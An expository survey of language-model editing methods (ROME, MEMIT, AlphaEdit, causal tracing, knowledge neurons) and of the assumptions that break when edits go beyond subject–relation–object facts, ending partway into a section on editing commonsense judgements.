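# Editing knowledge beyond subject–relation–object facts in language models

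## How a single fact is edited in a language model

Model editing means changing a trained language model's knowledge or behavior without retraining it from scratch. A model's training data stops at some date and contains errors, so some of its answers are outdated or wrong from the start, and retraining a large model to correct a few statements is far too expensive. Editing methods instead change a few of the model's weights (the numbers set during training) or add something around the weights. The goal is a model that gives the new answer and otherwise behaves as before.

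The best-known methods edit facts that can be written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). Much of what people would like to change in a model does not fit this form, including commonsense judgements, rules, long passages and personality traits, but many attempts to edit these start from methods built for triples.

### Inside the model

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from the ones before it. Almost all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used in much editing research, has 48 layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Each layer updates it by adding the outputs of two blocks. The attention block brings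 in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately. A hidden state therefore depends only on its own token and the tokens before it.

Most weight editors work on the feed-forward block, which has two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that this block works like a lookup table, as Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, recount. There are two ways to spell the idea out, which Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, set side by side. Geva's version treats each neuron as one entry in the table, with its own key and value. The version that editors use treats the whole layer at once: the key k is the vector that enters the second matrix W at a chosen token, and the value is the vector Wk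 that comes out. (Attention blocks have "keys" and "values" too, but they are unrelated.)

### What an edit asks for

To elicit a triple from a model, a researcher writes a prompt containing the subject and relation and checks whether the model continues with the object. For example, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" should lead to "basketball". An edit request pairs such a prompt with a new target, here "baseball". The edit scope is the set of inputs whose outputs the edit should change. It includes rewordings of the prompt but not questions about other athletes.

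Researchers usually score an edit on four measures.

| Measure | Definition | Example after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How often the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit | "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" → baseball |
| Generalisation | How often the new answer also appears when the prompt is reworded | "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" → baseball |
| Locality | How far outputs outside the edit scope stay as they were | "What sport does Kobe Bryant play?" → still basketball |
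| Portability | How often the model uses the edited content correctly in questions that depend on it | "How many players does a team in Michael Jordan's sport field?" → nine |

Many papers call reliability "efficacy" and locality "specificity". *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) introduced portability later than the other criteria, because the usual rewordings were too easy a test. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates portability with an edit to the name of the US president, after which the model should also give the president's correct party.

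Most of the scores come from two datasets, zsRE and CounterFact. zsRE consists of factual questions, and an answer counts only if it is the model's top prediction. CounterFact has 21,919 records, each with a deliberately false target, so a model cannot pass by already knowing the answer. In CounterFact's original scoring, an edit succeeds if the new object becomes more probable than the old one, so choosing between the two at random would score about 50%.

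### Finding where to edit

Locate-then-edit methods first pick layers and token positions, then compute a weight change there. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced this pattern in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, using causal tracing to search for the locations and ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to make the edit.

Causal tracing runs the model three times on one prompt, say "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right continuation is "Seattle".

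1. In the clean run the model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher records every hidden state and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens as they enter the network. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restored run the noise stays, but the researcher puts back one hidden state from the clean run, at one token and one layer, and lets the remaining computation proceed.

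The indirect effect of that hidden state is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. A large difference means this one vector carries much of what the model needs to produce the answer. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer gives a map of the indirect effect at each position.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. When Meng and colleagues restored only the feed-forward contribution at that position, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They also found a strong effect in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, as expected, since the answer must be present there just before the prediction.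 They hypothesized that middle-layer feed-forward blocks look up properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt. The value of these results for editing is disputed, because *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the tracing effects only very weakly predicted where edits succeed.

### Writing the new fact

ROME edits the second feed-forward matrix W in one middle layer, using a key to represent the subject and a value to represent the new property.

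To compute the key, ROME runs the model on short texts, each made of a different random opening followed by the subject, and averages the vectors that enter W at the subject's last token. It averages them because the same subject produces slightly different vectors after different openings.

With all weights frozen, gradient descent searches for the value, a vector v*. This vector should make the new object likely after the prompt when it replaces the block's output at the subject's last token. The search also penalizes changes to how the model continues "[subject] is a". Without this penalty, an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris might also make the model stop treating it as a tower.

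What is left is algebra. The new matrix W′ should return exactly v* for the key k, and it should disturb the other associations in W as little as possible, in the least-squares sense. That problem has an exact solution:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The vector v* − Wk is the change the edit must make to the output. C is the covariance of keys (without subtracting the mean), which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text. Multiplying k by C⁻¹ shifts the update away from directions common among ordinary keys, where a change would do the most harm. The denominator scales the update so that W′k equals v*. The update is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name.

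The same formula gives the effect on any other key q that reaches the layer. Its output becomes Wq plus a share of the change, and the share is

(C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The share is 1 when q = k, and it can be any number, including zero or a negative one, for other keys. Every effect of the edit within the edited matrix, intended or not, depends on this share.

Its denominator can also go wrong. Following earlier reports, Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica, with "China" as the first and only subject token in the prompt. The denominator and the size of the update were three orders of magnitude outside their normal range, and this single edit raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, fiftyfold. Similar edits to Sri Lanka, whose name takes more than one token, and to Germany, which appeared in the middle of its prompt, did not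 cause this damage.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Let C be the identity matrix and let the subject's key be k = (1, 0), so the share of any key is its first coordinate. Suppose W returns (3, 1) for k and the search has found v* = (1, 4). The change is then (−2, 3).

A key at (0, 1) has a share of zero. Its output stays exactly as it was.

A key at (0.6, 0.8) is as long as k but points in a different direction, and its share of the change is 0.6. Its output moves by 0.6 × (−2, 3) = (−1.2, 1.8). If the key belongs to another name for the same subject, this movement is generalisation, though 0.6 of the change may not be enough to bring out the new answer. If it belongs to a different landmark in Seattle, the same movement is damage, and the model's answer for that landmark may also shift towards Paris. The calculation is the same in both cases, and both effects come from the geometry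 of the keys, which the model learned during training.

In real models this geometry is often unhelpful. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured a normalised version of the share in a Llama 2 model on 100 CounterFact cases. When they replaced the subject with another name ("Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia") or shuffled its tokens, the similarity generally fell from 1.0 to below 0.4, sometimes to the level of random keys. When they added long unrelated text to the prompt, it ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. Keys of different people, such as Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant, also overlapped.

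ROME nonetheless scores well on reworded prompts, and the key's position at the end of the name helps explain why. A hidden state does not depend on later tokens, so "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "Michael Jordan's profession is" produce the same key there. The edit therefore applies in full to any rewording that keeps the name and the words before it unchanged. It also applies in full to sentences about other properties of Michael Jordan, which is why the search for v* needs the penalty.

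On CounterFact with GPT-2 XL, ROME reached 100% reliability and 96.4% generalisation, and the edited model still answered 75.4% of questions about neighbouring subjects correctly, against 78.1% before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100% reliability, but only 40.4% on the neighbouring subjects. The methods also differed in the text their edited models generated. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the ROME model wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine. It still gave the physicist Robert Millikan's field as astronomy, the same error the unedited model had made. Two of the competing methods changed Millikan's field to medicine as well.

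Meng and colleagues acknowledged that ROME edits only one fact at a time and works in only one direction. Editing what the model produces after "The Space Needle", for example, does not change what it produces after "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". They also acknowledged that they had not studied logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

### Many facts at once

MEMIT extends ROME to thousands of edits. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, stack all the new keys into a matrix K₁ and all the missing changes into a matrix R, and compute one update for the whole batch:

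Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is the covariance of ordinary keys times a constant that sets the weight of old associations relative to new ones. ROME requires an exact fit to the new key–value pair, while MEMIT only minimizes the total squared error. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this relaxation as the main difference between the two objectives and as the step that makes a closed-form solution for batches possible.

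MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it edits layers 3 to 8, the range identified by causal tracing. The method searches for a hidden state at layer 8 that would produce the new object, and measures how far the current state is from it. It then changes layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap, layer 4 to close a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8. It measures the gap again after each step because changing one layer affects all the layers above it. After 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J with MEMIT, reliability was 96.7% and generalisation 89.7%. Accuracy on unrelated questions was 26.6%, almost the same as the unedited model's 27.0%. After 10,000 successive edits with ROME, the same three scores were 21.0%, 19.6% and 0.9%.

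MEMIT still trades new facts off against old ones. AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, introduced, tries to take the old facts out of the bargain. It collects the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia triples in a matrix K₀ and finds the directions that those keys hardly use. A projection matrix P then strips every other direction out of the update, which gives ΔP K₀ = 0: the preserved keys go in and the same values come out. The full formula is

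Δ = R K₁ᵀ P (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, so that new edits do not overwrite them, and the identity matrix I keeps the update small.

In the two-dimensional example, the projection protects a preserved key but increases the change to an unprotected one. Suppose (0, 1) is a preserved key and the fact to edit has its key at (0.6, 0.8). A plain rank-one update would apply 0.8 of the intended change to the preserved key. The projection removes the update's second coordinate, so the preserved key receives no change. But the update can then use only the first coordinate, so it has to be larger to reach its target. Without the term that limits the update's size, an unprotected key at (1, 0) receives about 1.67 times the intended change, compared with 0.6 times under the plain update.

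After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100, AlphaEdit had 98.9% reliability and 94.2% generalisation, while MEMIT had about 65% on both. Locality was 67.9% for AlphaEdit, 51.6% for MEMIT and 89.5% for the unedited model. AlphaEdit's guarantee covers the sampled keys in the edited layers, which may not include the keys for neighbours of an edited fact.

### Other families of methods

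Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the new answer. The fine-tuning baseline in *LOKI* (2026) trains only one feed-forward layer. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices, which a user can insert or remove.

A trained editor is a second network that learns in advance how to edit. MEND, the usual example, predicts a weight update from the gradient for a single edit example, as *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) describes.

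External-memory methods store edits outside the original weights and apply an edit when an input is similar enough to it. In SERAC, one of the baselines in *CounterMoral* (2026), a classifier predicts whether an input falls within the scope of an edit. If it does, a separate "counterfactual" model handles the input instead of the original model. GRACE and WISE are also external-memory methods.

In-context editing puts the new information in the prompt. IKE, its standard form, adds several worked demonstrations of the edit. The model's weights don't change, so the edit can't damage them, but the information has to be in the prompt every time.

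### Where the methods stand in 2026

Much recent work studies what happens when edits are made one after another. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared editing Llama 3 8B Instruct in a single batch with editing it one fact at a time. A batch of 10,000 edits worked, but when edits were made one at a time, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000, and the model lost its general language ability too. The researchers attribute this to the size of the accumulated weight change. Their upper bound on that change grows in proportion to the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits, and with the logarithm of that number for methods that take them into account, such as AlphaEdit. They derive a one-by-one update that gives the same result as the batch, though exactly so only if the edited layers have independent targets. Its upper bound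 does not grow with the number of edits. With this update, Qwen3-8B kept 91.3% reliability on CounterFact after 10,000 edits, but generalisation was only 49.0%.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the original AlphaEdit code in batches of 100 and confirmed the reliability, generalisation and locality scores at 2,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, reliability was 48% to 49% in all four models tested at that scale, which is about chance level on CounterFact. GPT-J returned to 97.8% after 10,000 edits, but they could not tell whether this was a real recovery or an artefact. The method also failed on two newer models after 2,000 edits, with reliability of 48.9% on Phi-3 and 45.3% on Gemma 2. Gemma 2 rescales the output of its feed-forward block before adding it to the hidden state, and they suspect that this breaks the assumption that the effect of a change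 to W reaches the hidden state unaltered.

Edited models seem to do worse on portability than on the other measures. In the single-edit tests of *Editing Large Language Models*, models edited with ROME, MEMIT or IKE answered more than half of the one-step follow-up questions correctly. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) scored ten editing methods on streams of edits, and only WISE showed appreciable portability, at about 10%.

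The newest editors still face a trade-off between generalisation and locality. The method in *ALOE* (2026) kept reliability at 95.5% or more and locality at 98.1% or more across three models and three benchmarks, in streams of up to 1,301 edits. Its generalisation to reworded prompts was between 21.7% and 47.2%. On Qwen3-8B, where ROME did not break down over the same streams, ROME generalised better, but its locality was 20% or lower.

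## Which assumptions fail when the target is not a single fact

The recipe for triples makes five assumptions, each at a different step. Computing the key assumes that one token, the last of the subject, can represent what the content is about. Searching for v* assumes that there is one short correct answer whose probability the search can raise. Editing the same few layers every time assumes that one band of layers holds the content. Using a single prompt assumes that one phrasing can represent the whole content. Scoring generalisation, locality and portability assumes that someone can list what should change and what should not.

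Most facts in CounterFact and zsRE come close enough to meeting these conditions. Other content tends to break at least one of them.

| Assumption | Content that breaks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One subject token can serve as the key | Dispositions, many rules | "Point out mistakes even when the user seems sure" names no subject |
| There is one short correct answer | Passages, procedures | "How do I restart the pump?" needs six steps in order |
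| One band of layers holds the content | Possibly commonsense judgements and rules | "Glass breaks when dropped" depends on the verb as much as on the noun |
| One phrasing stands for the whole | Rules | Speed is distance over time, whether in a sentence, a formula or a word problem |
| One can list what should and should not change | Events | "The port has closed for a month" affects prices and jobs by unknown amounts |

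These assumptions also fail for some triples. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) points out that CounterFact asks for Tom Hanks's profession and expects "actor", but a Google search lists 13 professions for him. The paper also notes that zsRE labels the claim "Los Angeles is known for its food" as false.

### Does an edit work best where the fact is?

Causal tracing identified the middle layers by averaging over many facts, but individual facts vary a lot. When *Does Localization Inform Editing?* traced 652 facts in GPT-J, many had their strongest effects at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, whereas ROME and MEMIT edit within layers 4 to 9 (counting from 1). If tracing shows where to edit, each fact should be easiest to edit at the layers where its own tracing effect is large.

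The researchers tested this on individual facts, using only those that GPT-J already completed correctly. They measured a layer's tracing effect as the fraction of the lost probability recovered when they restored the feed-forward outputs of five layers, that layer and its neighbours. They then used ROME to edit each fact separately at each of nine layers. An edit's score was the rise in the new object's probability divided by the largest possible rise, so an edit that raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 scored 0.75.

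At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so facts with larger tracing effects at that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict within a layer, and much of the variance explained by the choice of layer probably reflects ROME's failure at the last one. But the result also held where scores were not near-perfect. The researchers repeated the analysis with MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and with other tasks such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance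 on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

Tracing did best on an artificial task in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer even with noise on the subject's tokens. Tracing itself creates almost the same situation. Even there, it added only about 3 points when the editing method was fine-tuning.

The researchers hypothesize that an edit can succeed at a layer that doesn't seem to hold the fact because information about the subject builds up gradually from layer to layer, and a strong enough change at one layer can override what the others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They also credit tracing with drawing attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

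These findings come from short English prompts with factual completions, in models of at most 6 billion parameters, and the researchers warn that other forms of knowledge may behave differently. Still, they change what a tracing result can show about other content. If a commonsense judgement traces to a verb, or the different forms of a rule trace to different layers, that is a reason to try editing there, but only edits made at many places can show whether the location is a good one.

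### Grammar localises too

A related idea, proposed by Dai and colleagues in 2022, is that two to five feed-forward neurons, which they called knowledge neurons, are enough to store a fact. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search for neurons on grammar to see whether this was special to facts.

Grammar is a cleaner test than facts because each correct sentence can be paired with an incorrect one that differs by one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, researchers looked for neurons that strongly affected the choice between singular "this" or "that" and plural "these" or "those". They scored each neuron by raising its activation in steps from zero to its normal value and adding up the gradient of the correct word's probability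 at each step.

One neuron appeared in the search results for 93% of the word pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Another appeared in the results for every pair with "these" or "those". Facts and grammar were localised to about the same degree, and their neurons were in the same upper layers. So finding a small set of neurons behind an output is weak evidence that those neurons hold knowledge in particular.

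Niu and colleagues then switched off the plural neuron. Plural words became less likely, including "both" and "several", which had not been used in the search. Most singular words became more likely. But "scattered" also became less likely, even though it isn't a plural word (one can speak of scattered rioting). It does usually come before plural nouns, so the neuron seems to track which words occur together, and this only partly matches the grammatical rule.

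Switching off the neurons for agreement changed the model's probabilities but overturned at most 5.2% of its choices between the right and wrong word. Editing knowledge neurons is also unreliable for facts. Niu and colleagues cite results from *Editing Large Language Models* in which its reliability on CounterFact ranged from 1.66% for GPT-J to 47.86% for T5-XL.

ROME is far more reliable, at over 96% in Niu and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, but its edits were narrow in a different way. After an edit changed "dentist" to "lawyer" in "To treat my toothache, I should see a dentist", the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues also used ROME to change the verb after "The authors near the taxi drivers" from "are" to "is". The edited model then wrote "The authors near the dancers is" but still wrote "The pilots near the taxi drivers' cabins are", so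 the edit had changed agreement for one noun rather than the general rule.

Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward blocks hold patterns of word use, and that calling these patterns knowledge is misleading. But they don't share the pessimism of *Does Localization Inform Editing?* about understanding a model's mechanism. They think the explanation has been too narrow, and that studying attention and whole circuits as well as feed-forward weights will lead to better control.

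### Searching for good layers directly

If tracing is a poor guide, one can try every layer and see which works. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) does this for five datasets on GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B. Using R-ROME, a more stable variant of ROME, it compares the best layer for each edit with the single layer that did best over the whole dataset.

For short facts, the single layer was nearly as good as the best layer for each edit. On zsRE with GPT-2 XL, reliability was 99.9% with the single layer and 100% with the best layer for each edit. The difference was not statistically significant in five of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset. The good layers differed between models but changed little between datasets. This fits the earlier finding that the choice of layer matters a great deal, while the traced location of the particular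 fact hardly matters.

Trying every layer is slow, so Datta and colleagues estimate the best one from gradients, without making any edits. For each layer L they compute the gradient of the loss on the query with its old answer, and the gradient on the same query with its new answer, both with respect to that layer's weights. The layer's score is the sum of the products over a sample of queries:

score(L) = Σ g_old(L) · g_new(L)

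The method edits the layer with the highest score. A layer scores high when the weights that matter for the old answer are also the ones that training on the new answer would change, in a similar direction. Computing the scores was about 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer.

The improvement in editing was smaller. On GPT-2 XL, a combined score over all the measures averaged 1.94% higher than with the layer chosen by tracing. On zsRE, the method beat randomly chosen layers by an average of 8.69% across the three models.

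On WikiBio, whose entries are much longer than those in the other datasets, GPT-2 XL's reliability depended heavily on how the layer was chosen.

| How the layer was chosen | Reliability on WikiBio, GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|
| Causal tracing | 68.9% |
| Gradient score | 74.8% |
| Best single layer, found by trying all | 82.6% |
| Best layer for each text, found by trying all | 89.0% |

The last row overstates the benefit of choosing a layer for each text, because the best layer was selected after seeing every result. Gemma 3 showed a similar gap, from 85.4% with the best single layer to 93.0% with a layer chosen for each text, while Llama 2 stayed above 99% either way. So the assumption of one good layer holds well for short facts, but for longer content it depends on the model. Datta and colleagues also report gains over tracing on long-form and unstructured edits, which suggests that a gradient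 search is a sensible starting point for those edits too.

### When the subject carries the whole edit

A ROME edit applies in full to every sentence that begins with the subject's name, so the edited model has to use the rest of the sentence to tell whether the new answer is relevant. *Causal Path Alignment* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) found that the model often fails to do this.

They trace the problem to the search for v*, in which nothing requires the relation to play a part. In the first steps of the search, the gradients were large at two places, the last token of the subject and the last token of the relation, so both routes were open. The researchers then ran causal tracing before and after 100 edits. The effect of the subject's last token had grown dramatically, and that of the relation's last token much less. In the limiting case, the probability of the new object given the subject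 and relation is about the same as its probability given the subject alone:

P(new object | subject, relation) ≈ P(new object | subject)

The researchers call this the subject-dominant shortcut. Because of it, an edit that changes Lionel Messi's citizenship to German can also change what the model writes about his family.

Relation specificity measures this damage, and it is high when the new object stays out of answers about the subject's other properties. ROME scored 45.7% on GPT-2 XL and 70.7% on Qwen2.5 7B, while AlphaEdit scored 41.2% and 65.0%. AlphaEdit's projection protects a sample of other keys, but this damage happens at the edited subject's own key, where the edit is meant to take effect.

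Their remedy splits the search into two steps. They first search for a hidden state at the relation's last token, in a later layer, that leads to the new object. Then they search for a value at the subject that makes the model's normal computation produce this hidden state. The new answer therefore has to pass through the part of the prompt that states the relation. Relation specificity rose to 72.2% on GPT-2 XL and 92.2% on Qwen2.5 7B, but reliability fell from 99.8% to 96.2% on Qwen2.5 7B, and from 100% to 92.0% when they added the remedy to AlphaEdit.

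When the target is a triple, the shortcut harms other facts about its subject. Rules and events are probably more exposed to it, because most of their content is not contained in a name. An edit stating that a bridge collapsed after a flood is of little use if it only makes the word "collapsed" more likely whenever the bridge is mentioned. The remedy also needs a relation with a recognisable last token, which a disposition or a long procedure doesn't have.

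### Several facts and several phrasings

A passage about one person contains many facts with the same subject, so storing them all would require one key to return many values, but a matrix returns only one output for each input. MEMIT-Merge, an extension of MEMIT, therefore searches for a single value that makes each new answer likely after its own prompt.

Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, found that such edits hold when the prompt is a statement like the one used for the edit, but often fail when it is a question or an instruction. They explain the failure by comparing two distances. The first is how much random noise can be added to the value before the model loses the new answer. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this averaged 92.9 for an isolated fact, but only 23.3 when one value had to serve several facts. The second is how far the edited layer's output moves when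 the statement becomes a question or an instruction. This was about 26.1, slightly more than the limit of 23.3 for several facts.

Rewording puts different words before the name, which changes the key only slightly, with a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.92 between keys. But the update formula contains the inverse of the covariance matrix C, which magnifies differences in directions that ordinary keys rarely use. When the researchers replaced C with the identity matrix, the movement fell to 17.4, back within tolerance.

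They argue that this is safe for locality because the keys of different subjects are already almost at right angles. Yan and colleagues found that the keys of different people overlapped, which is a reason for some caution, although they used a different model and a different measure of similarity.

Their method, RoSE, drops C and searches for the value using several phrasings of each fact at once. On instruction-style queries to the same model, it raised reliability from 75.5% to 86.7% and generalisation to reworded queries from 52.8% to 63.8%, with locality almost unchanged. On facts about people taken from long conversations, RoSE scored 21.9% for word overlap with the right answer, compared with 15.9% for MEMIT-Merge. The researchers say they have not adapted the method to unstructured knowledge. It also needs all the facts about a subject at the same time, so it doesn't accommodate new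 facts that arrive later.

### Which consequences should follow?

The remaining assumption is about scope, which raises a problem even before anyone edits the model. Hase and colleagues treat editing as belief revision, the philosophical question of how a rational person should change their beliefs after learning something new. Under a classical theory from 1985, the person should keep their beliefs consistent and give up those that explain the least. Philosophers have proposed many ways to decide which beliefs explain the least, but none is generally accepted.

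An edit request may not determine which other facts should change. Suppose a model is edited to say that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, Canadian, or of some other nationality, so the edit doesn't determine a correct answer when someone asks the model for Obama's nationality. A benchmark that counts "American" as correct adds an assumption that isn't in the edit request. Denials often leave the new fact open too. An edit saying that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't specify the new address.

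Other consequences are only probable. If the model learns that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate, its estimate of the chance that the animal is venomous should change, but few people could say by how much, and experts might reasonably disagree. The consequences of very strange edits are even less clear. If the moon were made of cheese, the Apollo missions might have brought back cheese and reported it as rock, but the edit doesn't settle whether they did.

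The implications of an edit also depend on the model's existing beliefs, just as two rational people with different background beliefs can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Edit requests rarely include a source or a degree of certainty. A person would treat "The Space Needle is in London" differently depending on whether it came from a novel, a rumour or an official announcement, but an editing method receives only a prompt and a target.

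It may be unclear whose beliefs the edit is meant to change. A language model learns from text by many authors, and on one view it represents the beliefs of whichever author or character the context suggests. An edit made in one context might then fail in another because the model is imitating someone else. Hase and colleagues point out that training a model to be truthful counteracts this imitation, but nobody knows by how much.

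Portability tests are useful, and they mostly check consequences that are certain to follow from an edit. But testing only those consequences leaves out facts that should probably, but not certainly, change. If a locality test includes such a fact, it penalizes a model for sensibly revising it.

### A comparison with an ideal reasoner

Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world in which they could calculate the correct answers for probable consequences. They took people, places and properties from the Wikidata database and generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences, such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". Some properties, such as a person's occupation, depended on others, such as where the person had studied. The researchers trained an 83-million-parameter transformer from scratch on these sentences, and it memorised more than 90% of the 100,000 true facts.

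They gave the same sentences to a Bayesian model, which learns by counting. For each subject and relation it starts with a count of one for every possible object, adds one each time a sentence states that object, and divides by the total. For a property that depends on another, it averages over the possibilities:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

The sum runs over all schools. Suppose that 80% of people from school A are architects, but only 10% of people from school B. If the model assigns a 95% probability to Green having attended A and 5% to B, the probability that he is an architect is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.765. After an edit that swaps these probabilities, it is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.135. An ideal reasoner would therefore stop calling him an architect, even though the edit was only about his school.

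The researchers edited the transformer with a rank-one form of LoRA on its second feed-forward matrices and compared it with the Bayesian model on 5,000 test cases. The most revealing cases are those where the edit should change the answer to a dependent question. The table gives the share of answers that agreed with the Bayesian model's. In the last column, the Bayesian model's answers take the edit into account.

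| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The dependent fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| The same relation for another subject | 91% | 90% |
| The dependent relation for another subject | 98% | 98% |

This edit is excellent by reliability and by locality for other subjects, but the dependent answers failed almost completely. Over all 5,000 cases, including those where the dependent answer should have stayed the same, agreement on that answer fell from 93% to 76%.

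The edited model also failed to connect different statements of the same fact. After it learned that the writer Grace Stone Coates had studied at San Salvador University, it still did not assign a high probability to a sentence saying that this claim was true.

The 1% figure is not a reliable estimate for large models, because the transformer was tiny, had seen only artificial sentences, and gave inconsistent probabilities to logically related sentences even before the edit. The researchers say a larger model might do better. They also used LoRA, so the experiment doesn't measure ROME or MEMIT directly. But it does show that an edit can score high on reliability and locality even when the model updates almost none of the facts that depend on it.

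### Writing an edit request

A prompt and a target are not enough to specify an edit that goes beyond a single triple. It helps to settle five things before choosing a method. A shop might, for instance, want its assistant to know a new rule that refunds over £100 need a manager's approval.

1. Its content. Write the rule out in full, with its conditions, exceptions and source, and say how certain the model should be. "Refunds over £100 need" followed by "approval" leaves out who has to approve. If several answers would be acceptable, list them.

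2. The forms it takes. The assistant may meet the rule as a statement, as a question from a customer, as an instruction to process a refund, or as a case in which nobody mentions the rule at all ("I'd like to return this £140 coat"). Write examples of each, and keep some back for testing.

3. Its consequences. Separate the certain ones from the probable and the undetermined. The £140 coat certainly needs approval. Large refunds will probably take longer. Whether customers will buy fewer expensive coats is undetermined, and a test shouldn't demand a particular answer.

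4. What must stay. Start close to the edit, because the subject-dominant shortcut does its damage there. A £60 refund still needs no approval, and the time limit for returns is the same as before. Then check other shops' refund rules and the assistant's general abilities.

5. How long it must last. A rule for the Christmas season can go in the prompt, or in a LoRA module that the shop removes in January. A permanent rule has to survive whatever edits come after it, so the request should estimate how many there will be and when to test the rule again.

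## Correcting commonsense judgements

Commonsense knowledge covers what happens or could happen in everyday life, such as what people eat and which materials soak up liquid. A language model that correctly names the capital of France can still classify "A tree kicks a ball" as plausible. Editing methods built for subject–relation–object triples can't easily correct this kind of mistake, because they need a single answer whose probability they can raise.

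As Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, "People eat" can continue with rice, meat or bread, so a model's top completion is a poor test of whether it can tell plausible events from implausible ones. Changing "rice" to "bread" corrects nothing, and if the model also gives a high probability to "gravel", the edit may leave that mistake in place.

Some facts also have several right answers. *SetKE* (2025) edits the whole set of valid objects, for example changing the Roman Empire's continents from {Europe, Asia} to {Africa, Asia}. This requires a complete list of objects, which is possible for continents but not for everything that people eat. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) leaves out relations such as "has child", because a model's answer could differ from the expected one and still be correct. *Evaluating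 the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) has the model judge whether a complete statement about Kafka is true, because a prompt such as "Kafka has written" can end in many ways.

Gupta and colleagues also used judgements, having their model read a complete statement, such as "Soil absorbs oil", and answer True or False. Each statement has one right label, even if soil absorbs many other things. The study therefore doesn't need to assume that there is a single right object, but its statements still consist of a subject, a verb and an object.

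### How MEMIT-CSK works

MEMIT-CSK extends MEMIT to commonsense knowledge. The researchers tested it on two datasets. PEP3k has 3,062 statements about physical events, some plausible and some not. 20Q has 5,096 statements that people wrote while playing "20 questions", such as "Sunglasses block sun". The models were GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, which are old and small. The figures below are for GPT-2 XL unless stated otherwise.

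The first step is to teach the model the task. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL judged 51.30% of the PEP3k validation statements correctly, about as well as guessing. After fine-tuning on 1,225 labelled statements, it reached 77.12%.

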